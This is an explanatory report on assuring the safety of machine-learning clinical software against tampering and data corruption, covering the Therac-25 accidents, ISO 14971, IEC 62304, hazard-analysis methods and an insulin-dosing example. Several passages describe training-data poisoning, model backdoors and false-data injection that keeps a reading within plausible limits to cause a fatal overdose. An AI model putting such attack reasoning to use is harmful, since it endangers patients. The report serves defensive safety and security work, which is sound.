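# Safety assurance of machine-learning clinical decision systems against tampering and data corruption

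## Clinical software that alters treatment, and the standards that govern its safety

A clinical decision system is software that informs or recommends a diagnosis, dose or treatment for a particular patient. Some of these systems follow rules written by people, while others contain a learned model, which is a function fitted to data. Either kind can injure a patient when it fails. False data can cause either kind to produce wrong output in use, but it can also corrupt a learned model during training. Safety assurance means showing, with evidence, that such a system is acceptably safe for its stated use.

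*Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) counts more than a thousand machine-learning devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2024, about three quarters of them for radiology. But engineers and regulators developed their assurance methods on older software, and the best-known failure of those methods involved software that did not use machine learning.

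### Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) brought the Therac-25, a linear accelerator for cancer treatment, to market in late 1982. The machine accelerated electrons and treated shallow tumours directly with the electron beam, which scanning magnets spread to a safe concentration. For deeper tumours, the beam struck a target to produce X-rays, which then passed through a flattening filter. The filter absorbed so much of the radiation that X-ray mode needed a beam current about 100 times greater. The magnets, target and filter sat on a rotating turntable, and the computer had to turn the right set into the beam's path.

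With the turntable in the wrong position, the concentrated beam could reach the patient. Safety engineers call the beam a hazard, meaning a potential source of injury. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes someone to the hazard, in this case a patient lying under the beam while the turntable is out of place, and the harm is the resulting burn.

Eleven Therac-25 radiation therapy machines went into service, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, they massively overdosed six patients at four hospitals. Three of the six died from the overdose or its complications, including one who already had terminal cancer. No formal accident inquiry took place, so the standard account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), which they pieced together from lawsuits, correspondence and government records.

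An earlier machine in the same line, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks, which are circuits and mechanical devices that keep the beam off unless the parts are in place, whatever the computer does. On the Therac-25, AECL gave much of this work to the software and decided not to duplicate all of the hardware. An accident at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986 showed the danger of that decision. The operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed that she wanted electrons, corrected the entry and returned to the bottom of the screen within about eight seconds. Meanwhile, one part of the program had begun to set the magnets for X-rays, which also took about eight seconds, and after the first moments it no longer checked for edits. Another part moved the turntable according to the corrected entry. The turntable position therefore did not match the beam settings, and the software appears to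 have had no check for such a mismatch. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, but later simulations indicated that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads over an area of about a square centimetre.

After the accidents at Tyler, a physicist at the University of Chicago found the same programming error in his Therac-20. New students there edited the settings in unusual sequences, and for as long as the centre had owned the machine, this had tripped its breakers and blown its fuses. Each time, the protective circuits had kept the beam off. The same error was therefore a nuisance on the Therac-20 but lethal on the Therac-25, which is unusually direct evidence for Leveson and Turner's conclusion that safety is a quality of the whole system and cannot be judged from the software alone. A different error caused the overdose of January 1987 at Yakima, in Washington State. The software skipped its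 check of the turntable whenever a one-byte counter stood at zero, and because a byte cannot hold a number above 255, the counter returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator happened to press a button at that moment.

AECL had carried out a safety analysis in March 1983 using a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, with a probability attached to each. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and they excluded any that remained. The tree apparently included the computer only as hardware that might break. They gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and the selection of the wrong mode a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying either number. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices*, her later account of the case, that safety depended almost entirely on the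 software, which the analysis had left out.

AECL's safety figures also misled hospital staff after the accidents had begun. When the machine at Hamilton, Ontario, overdosed a patient in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the fault. It redesigned the switch anyway and told hospitals that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude, a figure from a calculation that had left out the most likely cause of the overdose. In December, a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn on her hip. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had ruled out the machine as the cause partly because of AECL's figure.

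In February 1987 an FDA official wrote that his centre could not possibly find every way the software might fail, and the agency insisted on hardware that would hold the turntable in position before the beam could start. The final repairs included a circuit, independent of the software, that stopped the beam after a single excessive pulse, and a separate sensor for the turntable. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended such a sensor in September 1985.

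### ISO 14971 and IEC 62304

Manufacturers now usually follow two international standards for this work, neither of which existed when AECL built its machine. ISO 14971, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers risk management for medical devices. The manufacturer first describes the device's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It then identifies the hazards and the sequences of events that could turn each into a hazardous situation. For each situation, it estimates the risk, defined as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and compares it with limits fixed beforehand. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer must reduce it, check that the measure works, and look for any new risks the measure introduces. After release, it must collect reports from the field and revisit its estimates.

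ISO 14971 ranks the ways of reducing risk, with designing out the hazard first, protective measures in the device second, and information for the user last. AECL's first response to the Tyler accidents fell in the last category. In April 1986 it sent clinics a letter telling them to stop using the cursor-up key, remove its cap and tape its contacts open. The letter mentioned neither the defect nor the danger, and the FDA rejected it within three weeks. A companion document, ISO/TS 24971-2, covers applying ISO 14971 to machine learning.

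IEC 62304, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), governs how a manufacturer develops and maintains medical software. It sets no level of performance that the software must reach. It prescribes activities, and records that prove someone carried them out:

- The manufacturer writes down the requirements, including those that control a risk. A safety requirement is a testable condition that someone derived from a hazard, for example that the beam must stay off unless the turntable is in position.
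- It lays out an architecture, which divides the software into parts and defines how they connect, and carries the division down to units, the smallest parts that it treats separately.
- It verifies the units, joins them and tests the joined parts, and finally tests the whole system against the requirements.
- Configuration control runs alongside. The manufacturer identifies every version of every part, approves each change before making it, and can say exactly which version a given hospital is running.
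- Further clauses cover maintenance, software risk management and the handling of problem reports.

The development of the Therac-25 looks very limited compared with this list. One person wrote the program over several years, in assembly language and with little documentation. When the FDA asked for a test plan, AECL replied that no single plan existed. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing but, when questioned, explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

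The safety class of a piece of software determines how much of IEC 62304 applies to it. Software is class A if it cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or if measures outside the software keep the remaining risk acceptable. If an unacceptable risk remains, the software is class B when the possible injury is not serious and class C when it could cause death or serious injury. Class A software needs requirements and system tests but no documented architecture. Class C software must meet all the standard's requirements, including a detailed design for each unit. The manufacturer must assume when classifying software that it will fail, so an independent safeguard can lower the class but a record of reliable service cannot. The same faulty code could therefore belong to a lower class in the Therac-20, where hardware interlocks protected patients, than in the Therac-25, where patients received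 overdoses.

These activities mostly test whether a team built what it set out to build. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, a review written thirty years after the accidents, argues that nearly all software accidents come from flawed requirements, but that most standards for critical software concentrate on the implementation. She bases this on three decades of taking part in investigations and reading accident reports, and gives no count. She considers the Therac-25 an exception because it had plain coding errors. If she is right, her objection applies more to IEC 62304 than to ISO 14971, which starts from hazards. Software built to flawed requirements can pass verification, which checks that it meets its stated requirements, and still fail validation, which checks that it serves its intended clinical use.

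The version of IEC 62304 in force dates from 2006 and was amended in 2015. Work on a second edition has been slow. One draft failed to win approval in 2018, according to a note in its successor, IEC's *Health software*, which the committee withdrew around the start of 2022. The first committee draft of the current attempt received just under 1,500 comments in 2025. In July 2026, the Johner Institute, a German consultancy for medical device makers, reported that a second committee draft would come next. It expected no final draft before 2028 and said publication might slip to 2029. The April business plan for IEC's medical equipment committee (IEC, 2026) also gives 2028 as the target.

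Several commercial pages have stated otherwise. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* gave 12 August 2026 as the publication date, and a later version changed it to late 2026 or beyond. MedDeviceGuide also said the standard would be published by August. A manufacturer planning a product should check the project's stage with IEC or a national standards body.

Drafts of the second edition of IEC 62304 widen the standard's scope from medical device software to health software in general. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) describes a plan to replace the three safety classes with two levels of rigour, the higher covering the current classes B and C. Until a new edition appears, makers of machine-learning models are working with a standard that has no provisions specific to such models.

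### How a learned model comes about

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules. A simple rule for a corrective insulin dose subtracts the target glucose from the patient's current glucose and divides the result by how much one unit of insulin lowers that patient's glucose. A reviewer can read this rule in the code, ask a diabetes specialist whether it is right, and trace it to a requirement. If the glucose reading is correct but the dose is wrong, the mistake is in the code or the patient's settings.

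A learned model has no such line. The developer chooses a general form of function with many adjustable numbers, the parameters, and collects past cases. Each case pairs the inputs x (glucose readings, meals, earlier doses) with the answer y that the model ought to give. Training then searches for the parameters θ that make the average error over the n cases as small as possible:

minimise over θ: (1/n) × [L(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ)]

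Here f(x; θ) is the model's output for inputs x, and L measures how far that output is from the recorded answer. A computer starts with arbitrary parameters, calculates a small adjustment that would reduce the error on a batch of cases, applies it, and repeats this many thousands of times. Some dosing systems instead use reinforcement learning, in which a score for the patient's subsequent glucose replaces the recorded answer. The data and the score determine the behaviour of these systems too.

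A low error on the training cases is weak evidence that a model works, since a flexible enough function can memorise those cases. The developer therefore holds back some cases from training and computes the error on those. This error, called the test score, predicts performance on new patients only as far as the held-back cases resemble them. To deploy the model, the developer usually fixes its parameters, saves them in a file and builds ordinary software to collect the inputs, run the model and display the result.

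IEC 62304 is well suited to both the software surrounding the model and the program that trains it. The training program is often short and may be entirely correct. But a correct training program will reproduce whatever regularities the data contain, including false ones, so the system can make a dangerous recommendation even if no line of code contains an error. Reading the model's parameters seldom helps reviewers either, because a single parameter rarely has a clinical meaning they could compare with a requirement.

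### Where corruption can enter

Data corruption is any departure of data from what someone measured or recorded, whatever the cause. Tampering is deliberate corruption of data, a model or other software. Mitra and colleagues describe three ways an adversary might corrupt a learned model: poisoning its training data, injecting false inputs during use, or altering its parameters through a compromised configuration file. Training data, inputs and parameters can also be corrupted by accident.

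| Place | By accident | By tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Glucose values in two different units, mixed in one column | Training-data poisoning: someone adds or alters records before the model learns from them |
| Inputs in use | A failing sensor that reads too low | False data injection: someone feeds altered readings to the model |
| Stored model | An interrupted update that leaves a damaged or outdated file | Someone changes the parameters or substitutes another model |

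The number of people an error affects depends on where it occurs. A false reading usually affects one patient for as long as it lasts, whereas corrupted training data affect everyone who uses the resulting model, and a damaged file affects everyone whose device holds that copy. Tampering also differs from accidental corruption because the person responsible can choose the error that does the most harm or attracts the least notice.

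A machine-learning clinical system can be corrupted in its inputs, its stored program or its training data. The Therac-25 had the first two but no training data. Its radiation detectors saturated under the concentrated beam and reported a dose far below the true one, so an input was corrupted by accident. AECL had not planned to test whether copies of its corrected software matched the original, but the FDA insisted on such a test.

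Current evidence mainly concerns input data. Mitra and colleagues cite an analysis of adverse events with machine-learning devices in which over 80 per cent of the reports involved missing or incorrect data at acquisition. Such reports favour faults that somebody noticed at the bedside. A model trained on corrupted records would still produce plausible output, which few users would have cause to report, so the figure cannot show that training data are a minor problem. Mitra and colleagues also read the public summaries that manufacturers file with the FDA, and for over 65 per cent of the devices they found either no description of how the manufacturer had assessed security risks or a method they considered inadequate. The true gap may be smaller, because a summary may omit work that the manufacturer did.

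Insulin-dosing software for diabetes is one example of such a system. One product that Mitra and colleagues describe, d-Nav, runs on a phone, takes glucose readings that the patient types in or that arrive through the cloud from a meter or sensor, and predicts an insulin dose. In a simplified version of such a system, a sensor on the body measures glucose and sends its readings to a phone, which passes them to a learned model stored on the phone or on a server. The model recommends a dose, and the patient decides whether to inject it. Different companies may have made the sensor, the phone and the model. Too much insulin can push blood glucose low enough to cause unconsciousness or death, and too little lets it climb, which over days can also be fatal. Often no clinician is present when the patient decides.

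Anyone who applies the two standards to this arrangement relies on six assumptions:

1. Someone can state the requirements. Verification needs a description of correct behaviour to compare the software with, and the developer of a learned model often has only examples.
2. Someone can estimate how probable a failure is. ISO 14971 makes probability one half of risk. Leveson denies that anyone can put a probability on a specific software flaw, and a person who causes the failure on purpose makes the estimate harder still.
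3. The data are trustworthy. In older software this meant mainly the inputs and the settings. For a learned model it extends to every record in the training set, some of them perhaps years old and from other hospitals.
4. The checks are independent of what they check. The circuits of the Therac-20 worked without the software, while in the Therac-25 the same computer positioned the turntable and confirmed its position.
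5. A competent person can catch a bad output. The operator at Tyler saw a display of 6 units delivered out of 202, on a type of machine that at another clinic reported some 40 underdoses on certain days, and she pressed the key to proceed.
6. Changes stay under control. Evidence about one version carries over to the next only if somebody knows what changed, and a learned model can become less accurate while its file stays the same, because patients, clinical practice and sensors change around it.

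## Hazard: tracing bad data to patient harm

In hazard analysis, analysts look for ways a system could injure a patient before an accident happens. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to identify hazards and hazardous situations but lets them choose the method. The common methods are failure tables, fault trees, guidewords and system-theoretic analysis, all devised for systems without learned models. They differ mainly in where the analyst starts, which affects whether the analyst identifies corrupted data as a possible cause of harm.

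### One false glucose reading

Suppose that a patient using the insulin-dosing system described earlier has a true glucose of 5.0 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), a normal value, but the model receives a reading of 15. The target is 6, and one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 2.5 mmol/L. If the model has learned to approximate the usual correction rule, it recommends

(15 − 6) / 2.5 = 3.6 units.

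That dose is enough to lower the patient's blood glucose by 3.6 × 2.5 = 9 mmol/L, but their true level is only 5.0 mmol/L. They would fall unconscious long before the insulin had taken full effect, and without sugar or medical help they could die. The rule would have recommended no insulin if it had received the true reading, which is already below the target.

The same arithmetic gives a general result. If r is the reading and g the true glucose, then for any reading above the target the dose lowers glucose by r − 6, and the patient ends at

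g − (r − 6) = 6 − (r − g).

The patient therefore ends up below the target by the error in the reading. The figure of 2.5 cancels out, so this holds however sensitive the patient is to insulin. A reading that is 2 mmol/L too high leaves the patient at 4, about the level doctors begin to call low, and an error of 10 is lethal unless somebody intervenes. The calculation leaves out meals, earlier insulin that is still working and the body's own defences against low glucose, but it gives the analyst a size of error to look for.

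Under ISO 14971, the insulin is the hazard. The hazardous situation is a patient with a glucose of 5.0 mmol/L and a recommendation to inject 3.6 units, and the harm is unconsciousness or death. The false reading of 15 mmol/L can't be identified from its value alone, because people with diabetes often have such readings after a meal. A failing sensor, sugar on the skin during a finger-prick test, or an attacker who alters the message can all produce it.

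### Failure tables and fault trees

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts. The analyst lists every component, then the ways in which each could fail, called its failure modes, and follows each failure forward to the patient. A short table for the insulin system might look like this:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect on the patient | How anyone would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
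| Sensor | Reads 15 when glucose is 5.0 | 3.6 units too many, severe low glucose | Only if the patient doubts the reading |
| Sensor | Sends nothing | No recommendation, possible delay in treatment | The screen shows no value |
| Radio link | Repeats an old reading | A dose suited to an hour ago | The time beside the reading |
| Learned model | Recommends the wrong dose for a correct reading | Too much or too little insulin | No obvious sign |
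| Screen | Drops the decimal point and shows 36 units | Tenfold overdose | The patient may find the number odd |

Many teams also score each row from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to rank the rows by priority. The first row would score 10 for severity and nearly 10 for difficulty of detection, so its rank would depend on a guess about frequency.

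FMEA suits equipment whose parts break in known ways. It makes the analyst examine every part and finds ordinary but deadly faults such as the missing decimal point. But an attacker can cause the overdose without breaking any part. The sensor measures 5.0 correctly, the phone receives a well-formed message containing 15, and the model computes the right dose for 15. An analyst who thought of this attack could add a row for it, but would not usually find it by asking how each part might fail.

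A fault tree runs in the opposite direction, from the injury back to its causes. The top event is that the patient injects insulin at a glucose of 5.0. This requires both that the screen shows too high a dose and that the patient follows it, so the analyst joins these two events with an AND gate. An OR gate joins the possible causes of the high dose: a faulty sensor, a contaminated sample, an altered message, or a correct reading followed by an error in the model or the screen.

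The analyst next finds the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest sets of events that are enough to cause the top event. This tree has five, and each pairs one of the technical causes with the patient's acceptance. That pattern is hard to see in a table with one failure per row. The tree shows that a reliable check by the patient would block all five routes, and that the design as drawn has no other barrier. However, a cause that the analysts leave out of the tree contributes nothing to the result, a weakness already visible in AECL's analysis of the Therac-25.

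Both methods are standard for medical devices, but Mitra and colleagues argue that current security assessments overlook weaknesses in the learned model and the possibility of reaching it through surrounding equipment. In earlier work, they manually reviewed 15 authorised machine-learning devices, examining each device's model and known vulnerabilities in the equipment that supplies its data. They judged 11 of the 15 vulnerable to false data injection, which could cause harm ranging from loss of vision to death. The count comes from analysis on paper, not from attacks on all 11 devices.

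### Guidewords and the York study of heart medication

In the 1960s, engineers in the chemical industry began to examine plants pipe by pipe, asking of each flow what would happen if there were none of it, more of it, or if it ran backwards. They called the method a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD) applies the same idea to flows of information, with the guidewords omission, commission, early, late and incorrect. For the flow of readings from the sensor to the phone, they might prompt the following:

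- Omission: no reading arrives.
- Commission: the phone receives a reading that the sensor never sent.
- Early: the sensor sends values while it is still warming up.
- Late: the reading describes the patient's glucose an hour ago.
- Incorrect: the reading is 15 and the true value 5.0.

The guideword "commission" is useful here because it prompts the team to consider a message from some other source, even if nobody was thinking about attackers. However, the guidewords don't cover who might send such a message or how hard that would be.

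*A Framework for Assurance of Medication Safety using Machine Learning* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) applies SHARD to the care of patients who take beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, and then have an operation that opens the chest. If staff do not continue the drug afterwards, the patient is more likely to develop atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to a stroke. Continuing it is difficult after the oesophagus is removed, because the patient cannot swallow. Bisoprolol, a common beta-blocker, has no intravenous form, and staff can easily make mistakes when converting a tablet dose into an injected dose of another drug. Taking a beta-blocker while having an epidural for pain can also lower blood pressure dangerously.

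The team drew a flowchart of the decisions that the surgeon, doctor, pharmacist and nurse make, then applied the guidewords to it, working backwards from the nurse who gives the drug. With medical experts, they settled on five hazards: no beta-blocker, an unnecessary one, the wrong one, too little and too much. They dropped "early" and "late" as separate hazards because the harm from bad timing would show up as too little or too much. For each hazard they listed causes, possible ways of catching it, and effects. A patient might get no beta-blocker because a nurse withholds it when blood pressure is low, the prescribed form does not suit the available route, nobody prescribed it, the ward is short of staff, or an infusion pump has failed.

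Jia and colleagues list an inappropriate recommendation from the electronic patient record as one cause of both "too little" and "too much", but they do not give reasons why the recommendation might be wrong. In the same two rows, they list order entry in the electronic record as something that might help the doctor prescribe the right dose. The same system is thus both a cause of the error and a defence against it, so a corrupted record could undermine both the prescription and the check on it.

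Jia and colleagues then compared the experts' table with data from real patients. They took 7,202 hospital encounters from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care in the United States, and fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram of the statistical dependencies between variables. They report that failure to give the beta-blocker raised the likelihood of atrial fibrillation by 11 per cent. They also found that epidurals had a direct link with whether patients received the drug but none with low blood pressure, whereas the experts had assumed that an epidural matters only when it lowers blood pressure. Nurses may have been withholding beta-blockers from anyone with an epidural, including patients whose blood pressure was normal.

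This is a sensible way to look for causes that a group of experts has missed, but it has limits. The team could test only two of the causes of a missed dose, low blood pressure and epidurals, and the database had no data on staffing or pumps. The links are correlations, as the team warns, so the 11 per cent is weak evidence of what withholding the drug does. To identify atrial fibrillation, the team used every diagnosis code beginning with 427, but those codes also cover other disturbances of heart rhythm. When a hazard analysis is checked against hospital records, any corruption in those records carries over into the analysis.

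The York table lists two ways an infusion pump can fail. It can fail completely and deliver no drug, or run at the wrong rate and deliver too little or too much. Jia and colleagues point to a related project, Safety Assurance of Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM), which automates some of the cross-checks that staff make when giving intravenous drugs. The project also considers whether patients and clinicians would accept the technology. Such a cross-check catches a pump that departs from the prescription, but it would miss an error in the prescription itself caused by corrupted data, because the pump and the prescription would agree.

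Engineers outside medicine have begun to treat data as a source of accidents in its own right. The UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) publishes guidance that describes how data can fail and collects past accidents. In one, 43,000 people with Covid-19 mistakenly received negative test results.

### System-theoretic analysis

Leveson later developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) from her view that safety belongs to the whole system. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when no part breaks. The analyst draws the system as a set of loops. In each loop, a controller acts on a process and receives feedback about its state. In the insulin system, the process is the patient's glucose, the feedback is the sensor reading, and the model and the patient together act as the controller. An accident can follow when the feedback no longer matches the process,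 even if the controller responds correctly to the feedback.

The security variant, STPA-Sec, adds the possibility that someone causes the mismatch on purpose. It has five steps, here applied to the false reading. (STPA's own literature calls the dangerous state in the second step a hazard, where ISO 14971 would call it a hazardous situation.)

| Step | Insulin example |
|---|---|
| 1. Name the losses that nobody will accept | Death or serious injury from low or high glucose |
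| 2. Identify the states that could lead to them | A recommended dose that would take true glucose below 4 mmol/L |
| 3. List the control actions | The model recommends a dose, the patient injects it, the manufacturer releases a version of the model |
| 4. Find the circumstances that make each action unsafe | 3.6 units is correct at a true glucose of 15 and potentially fatal at 5.0. Any dose is unsafe if the reading is more than 2 mmol/L too high |
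| 5. Set constraints that keep the system out of those circumstances | The phone accepts readings only from this patient's sensor, and an unconfirmed reading never leads directly to a dose |

In the fourth step, the analyst considers four possibilities for each action: the controller omits it, performs it when it should not, performs it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Omitting an action can also harm the patient. If the true glucose is 15 but the model receives a false reading of 5.0, the patient gets no insulin and their glucose stays at 15.

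To get from the fourth step to the fifth, the analyst has to identify what could make a reading 10 mmol/L too high. The possible causes include the faulty sensor from the failure table, but also a person within radio range, malicious software on the phone, a compromised cloud service, and a relative who types in the wrong number. Each calls for a different constraint. For example, authenticating the sensor's messages doesn't protect against a faulty sensor, because the false value would arrive with a valid signature.

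In this small example, the failure table revealed the missing decimal point and the silent sensor, which the STPA-Sec steps did not show at this level of detail. STPA-Sec revealed the attacker who breaks nothing, and showed that the manufacturer's release of a model can also be unsafe. Only the fault tree showed that every route passes through the patient. A careful analyst could reach any of these findings by any of the methods, because they all help the analyst imagine what could go wrong and none guarantees a complete list. For a device that can kill, it is reasonable to use one method that starts from the parts and another that starts from the losses.

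Jia and colleagues accept that others have used STPA to analyse medication errors, but say it offers no good basis for comparing work as planners imagine it with work as staff do it. The same doubt applies to every method here, since the analyst always works from a diagram of the system. The problem is more serious for consumer medical systems, because the final system may not exist when the analyst draws the diagram. A patient may buy a model from one company and a glucose meter from another, and connect them at home.

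### SAMD, a partly automated analysis

In *SAMD* (May 2026), Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues present a tool for manufacturers that automates much of the later part of STPA-Sec for one kind of tampering, the injection of false data while a device is in use. They consider the first three steps manageable for a manufacturer, who knows the device and the clinical work around it. The last two require security knowledge that medical developers often lack, including the known weaknesses of every meter, camera or phone that a customer might connect.

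The analyst supplies a diagram of the system, a description of the device and the type of learned model inside it. SAMD first searches the device's documents for the technologies in use, such as Bluetooth or a particular operating system, and discards any name that does not appear word for word in the text. For each technology, it retrieves up to ten of the most recent entries from a public catalogue of security vulnerabilities and uses a language model to assess whether each vulnerability could let someone alter the device's data. Finally, a language model outlines how an attack through such a vulnerability might proceed and what it would do to the patient.

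The team tried the tool on five FDA-cleared devices. Only one, the insulin-dosing software d-Nav, works without direct involvement from a clinician. The others measure bone density from CT scans (ABMD), detect diabetic eye disease (IDx-DR), assess embryos for fertility treatment (KIDScore D3) and measure pulse and breathing from video (Oxehealth Vital Signs).

SAMD found all 30 technologies that the documents named. But public documents leave out a lot. They specified the hardware for only one of the five and the firmware for none. A manufacturer with internal documents would get a fuller result.

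The second stage retrieved 165 vulnerabilities, and the language model marked 57 of them as usable for false data injection. The researchers checked these 57 by hand and confirmed 36, which gives the reported precision of 63.2 per cent. For d-Nav, they confirmed four of nine. Fourteen of the 36 confirmed vulnerabilities had no patch yet.

Missed vulnerabilities are more serious than false alarms because they could lead to a patient's death, but the evidence on how often they occur is weaker. The researchers read a random 22 of the 108 entries that the language model had rejected and found none that mattered. If ten of the 108 had mattered, the sample would still have missed all ten about one time in eleven. The search also covered only ten recent entries per technology, and all but one of the 36 confirmed vulnerabilities dated from 2025. It could therefore miss older flaws in medical equipment,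 which often runs on old software. Mitra and colleagues noted, for example, that a retinal camera used with IDx-DR came with a computer running Windows 7, which Microsoft stopped supporting for most customers in 2020.

Hallajiyan and colleagues report an accuracy of 95.3 per cent for the written scenarios. A scenario counted as correct only if two other language models, used as judges, both accepted every step in it. The 95.3 per cent is the average of five device scores, which were 76.5 per cent for IDx-DR and 100 per cent for each of the rest. Averaging by device gives the single scenario for the embryo software the same weight as the 17 for IDx-DR. Of all 36 scenarios, 32 passed, or about 89 per cent.

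Even the lower figure overstates the tool's overall performance, because the researchers generated scenarios only from the 36 vulnerabilities they had already confirmed by hand. Without that check, SAMD would have written a scenario for each of the 57 candidates, and only 32 of those scenarios, about 56 per cent, would have both described a real vulnerability and satisfied the judges. The judges were language models assessing whether a scenario was consistent with the descriptions of the device and the vulnerability, and their agreement does not show that an attack would work. Nobody tried the attacks on the devices, although people did examine a sample of five scenarios, one per device, when choosing which language model to use, and found about 96 per cent of the chosen model's steps correct.

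SAMD still saves a lot of time. The slowest device took 191.64 seconds, while Hallajiyan and colleagues estimate that the same work would take about five and a half hours by hand. They recommend a final human review, which is essential given their numbers. At their rate of two minutes per entry, a person could check all 57 flagged vulnerabilities in under two hours. SAMD works best as a source of suggestions for the fourth and fifth steps. It does not cover accidental corruption, poisoned training data or altered models, so a manufacturer who relied on it alone would cover only one cell of the earlier table of entry points.

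### What ISO/TS 24971-2 adds

ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, the companion to ISO 14971 for machine learning, in June 2026. It goes through ISO 14971 clause by clause and suggests what a manufacturer should consider when the device contains a learned model. It adds no new process or requirements.

The most useful part for hazard analysis is a table of examples in an annex. According to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), the table has 15 rows, covering data quality, overfitting (a model that fits its training cases too closely to work on new ones), bias, data storage, excessive trust by users, problems with the model, functionality and diagnostic information. Each row lists a hazard, a sequence of events, the resulting hazardous situation, the harm and possible controls, so a manufacturer can check its own analysis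 against the table for gaps. NSF rates the table well above the shorter one in the earlier American document.

The specification gives no thresholds. It mentions how many patients a test should include, how reliable the people who label data should be and when drift should trigger action, but NSF found no number or method of measurement for any of these. In the insulin example, "Poor data quality could lead to a wrong dose" is a correct hazard-table entry, but the manufacturer has to add enough detail for someone to derive a test, as in "A reading more than 2 mmol/L too high could take the patient below 4". That detail came from the dosing rule and the physiology.

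The document also excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. On a literal reading, an insulin app would fall outside its scope if a language model interpreted the patient's typed description of a meal, even if an ordinary model set the dose. NSF considers the boundary unclear because large language models also meet the specification's own definition of machine learning. Its example is a language model restricted to choosing among fixed categories, which behaves much like the classifiers the document covers. Manufacturers of such products will have to decide for themselves whether the document applies and justify that decision in their risk files.

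The guidance on tampering is limited. The final draft that CEN, the European standards committee, put to a vote in February (CEN, 2026) includes information security among its topics and notes that ISO 14971 already covers security risks. It recommends that the risk team include someone who understands security measures for connected devices. It also lists control over who may access and modify data as one way to make a design inherently safe, and such control defends against training-data poisoning. But its clauses on risk analysis and risk control never mention an attacker, so they would not prompt an analyst to consider who might want a reading to be wrong.

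The draft proposes data-entry fields that accept only realistic values. These would reject a glucose of 150 mmol/L, a typical unit or decimal-point error, but would accept a false reading of 15 mmol/L. An attacker who knew the limit would stay within it. CEN does ask manufacturers to include "silent" failures, which give the user no sign, when they judge the remaining risk, and the false reading of 15 is one of these.

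A separate report, AAMI CR515:2025, covers cybersecurity threats particular to learned models, from data collection through maintenance, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). If a team keeps its safety and security analyses in different documents, and perhaps in different departments, someone needs to share the findings between them. A clinician is unlikely to see why a vulnerability in a glucose meter's radio link matters until someone else has worked out that it can lead to an injection of 3.6 units of insulin.

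### The row that nobody can fill in

All these methods work by dividing a system into pieces and considering how each might go wrong. This works well for the insulin system until the analyst reaches the learned model. The model had one row in the failure table, "recommends the wrong dose for a correct reading", and one branch in the fault tree, with nothing beneath it. The York table likewise had one undivided entry for a wrong recommendation from software.

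With the hand-written rule, the analyst could have gone further and worked out the dose that results from each possible mistake. Any of the rule's three values or two operations could be wrong, so the list of mistakes is short, and it is complete for the rule itself.

A learned model has no comparable list. Suppose its input is the last two hours of glucose readings, taken every five minutes. If each of the 24 readings can be any value from 2.0 to 25.0 in steps of 0.1, there are 231 possible values per reading and more than 10⁵⁶ possible histories. The model's failure modes are the regions of this space where its dose is dangerously wrong. The space is too large to search exhaustively, and reading the model's parameters seldom helps find them.

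Corrupted training data can create these regions while everything at the boundary looks normal. For example, mislabelled records could lead the model to act as if one unit of insulin lowered glucose by 1.25 mmol/L, half the true figure. If the sensor correctly reports a glucose of 15 mmol/L, the model recommends (15 − 6) / 1.25 = 7.2 units. That is enough to lower glucose by 18 mmol/L, which puts the patient in the same danger as before. Checking the reading would not help. A clinician might notice this error, because it would double every correction dose. But a model backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, could leave all other doses correct.

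An analyst can extend the STPA-Sec diagram backwards to include the hospitals that supply records, the people who label them and the program that trains the model. The extended diagram shows who could alter the training data and which constraints might prevent it. But training combines an altered record with thousands of others, so no hazard analysis can predict from that record alone which patients will get a different dose, or how different it will be.

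Engineers can treat a pressure valve as a unit with a few known ways of failing, without analyzing everything inside it, because physics and long experience limit what it can do. A valve that behaves well at two nearby pressures will almost always behave well between them. A flexible learned model comes with no such assurance, though the difficulty depends on the model. Mitra and colleagues list a brain-injury device, BrainScope, that uses a form of logistic regression, in which each input has a weight that a specialist can read. If a model has only a dozen weights, an analyst could go through them almost as if they were the terms of a written rule. A manufacturer who chooses a simpler model therefore gets a hazard analysis that covers more of the model's inner workings, perhaps with some loss of accuracy.

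The analysis is still useful for complex models when applied to their outputs. STPA-Sec showed that 3.6 units is unsafe at a true glucose of 5.0 without explaining why the model might recommend that dose. A constraint on that output protects the patient whether the cause is a faulty sensor, an attacker or a poisoned training set, provided that whatever enforces the constraint has a trustworthy measure of the true glucose.

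## How likely is a failure when someone may cause it on purpose?

Once an analyst has listed the ways a patient could come to harm, ISO 14971 requires an estimate of how probable and how severe each harm is. Van Vroonhoven's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* shows a typical chart for this, with severity ranging from minor to fatal and probability from improbable to frequent. A risk's position on the chart helps the manufacturer decide whether the risk is negligible, needs further reduction or is unacceptable.

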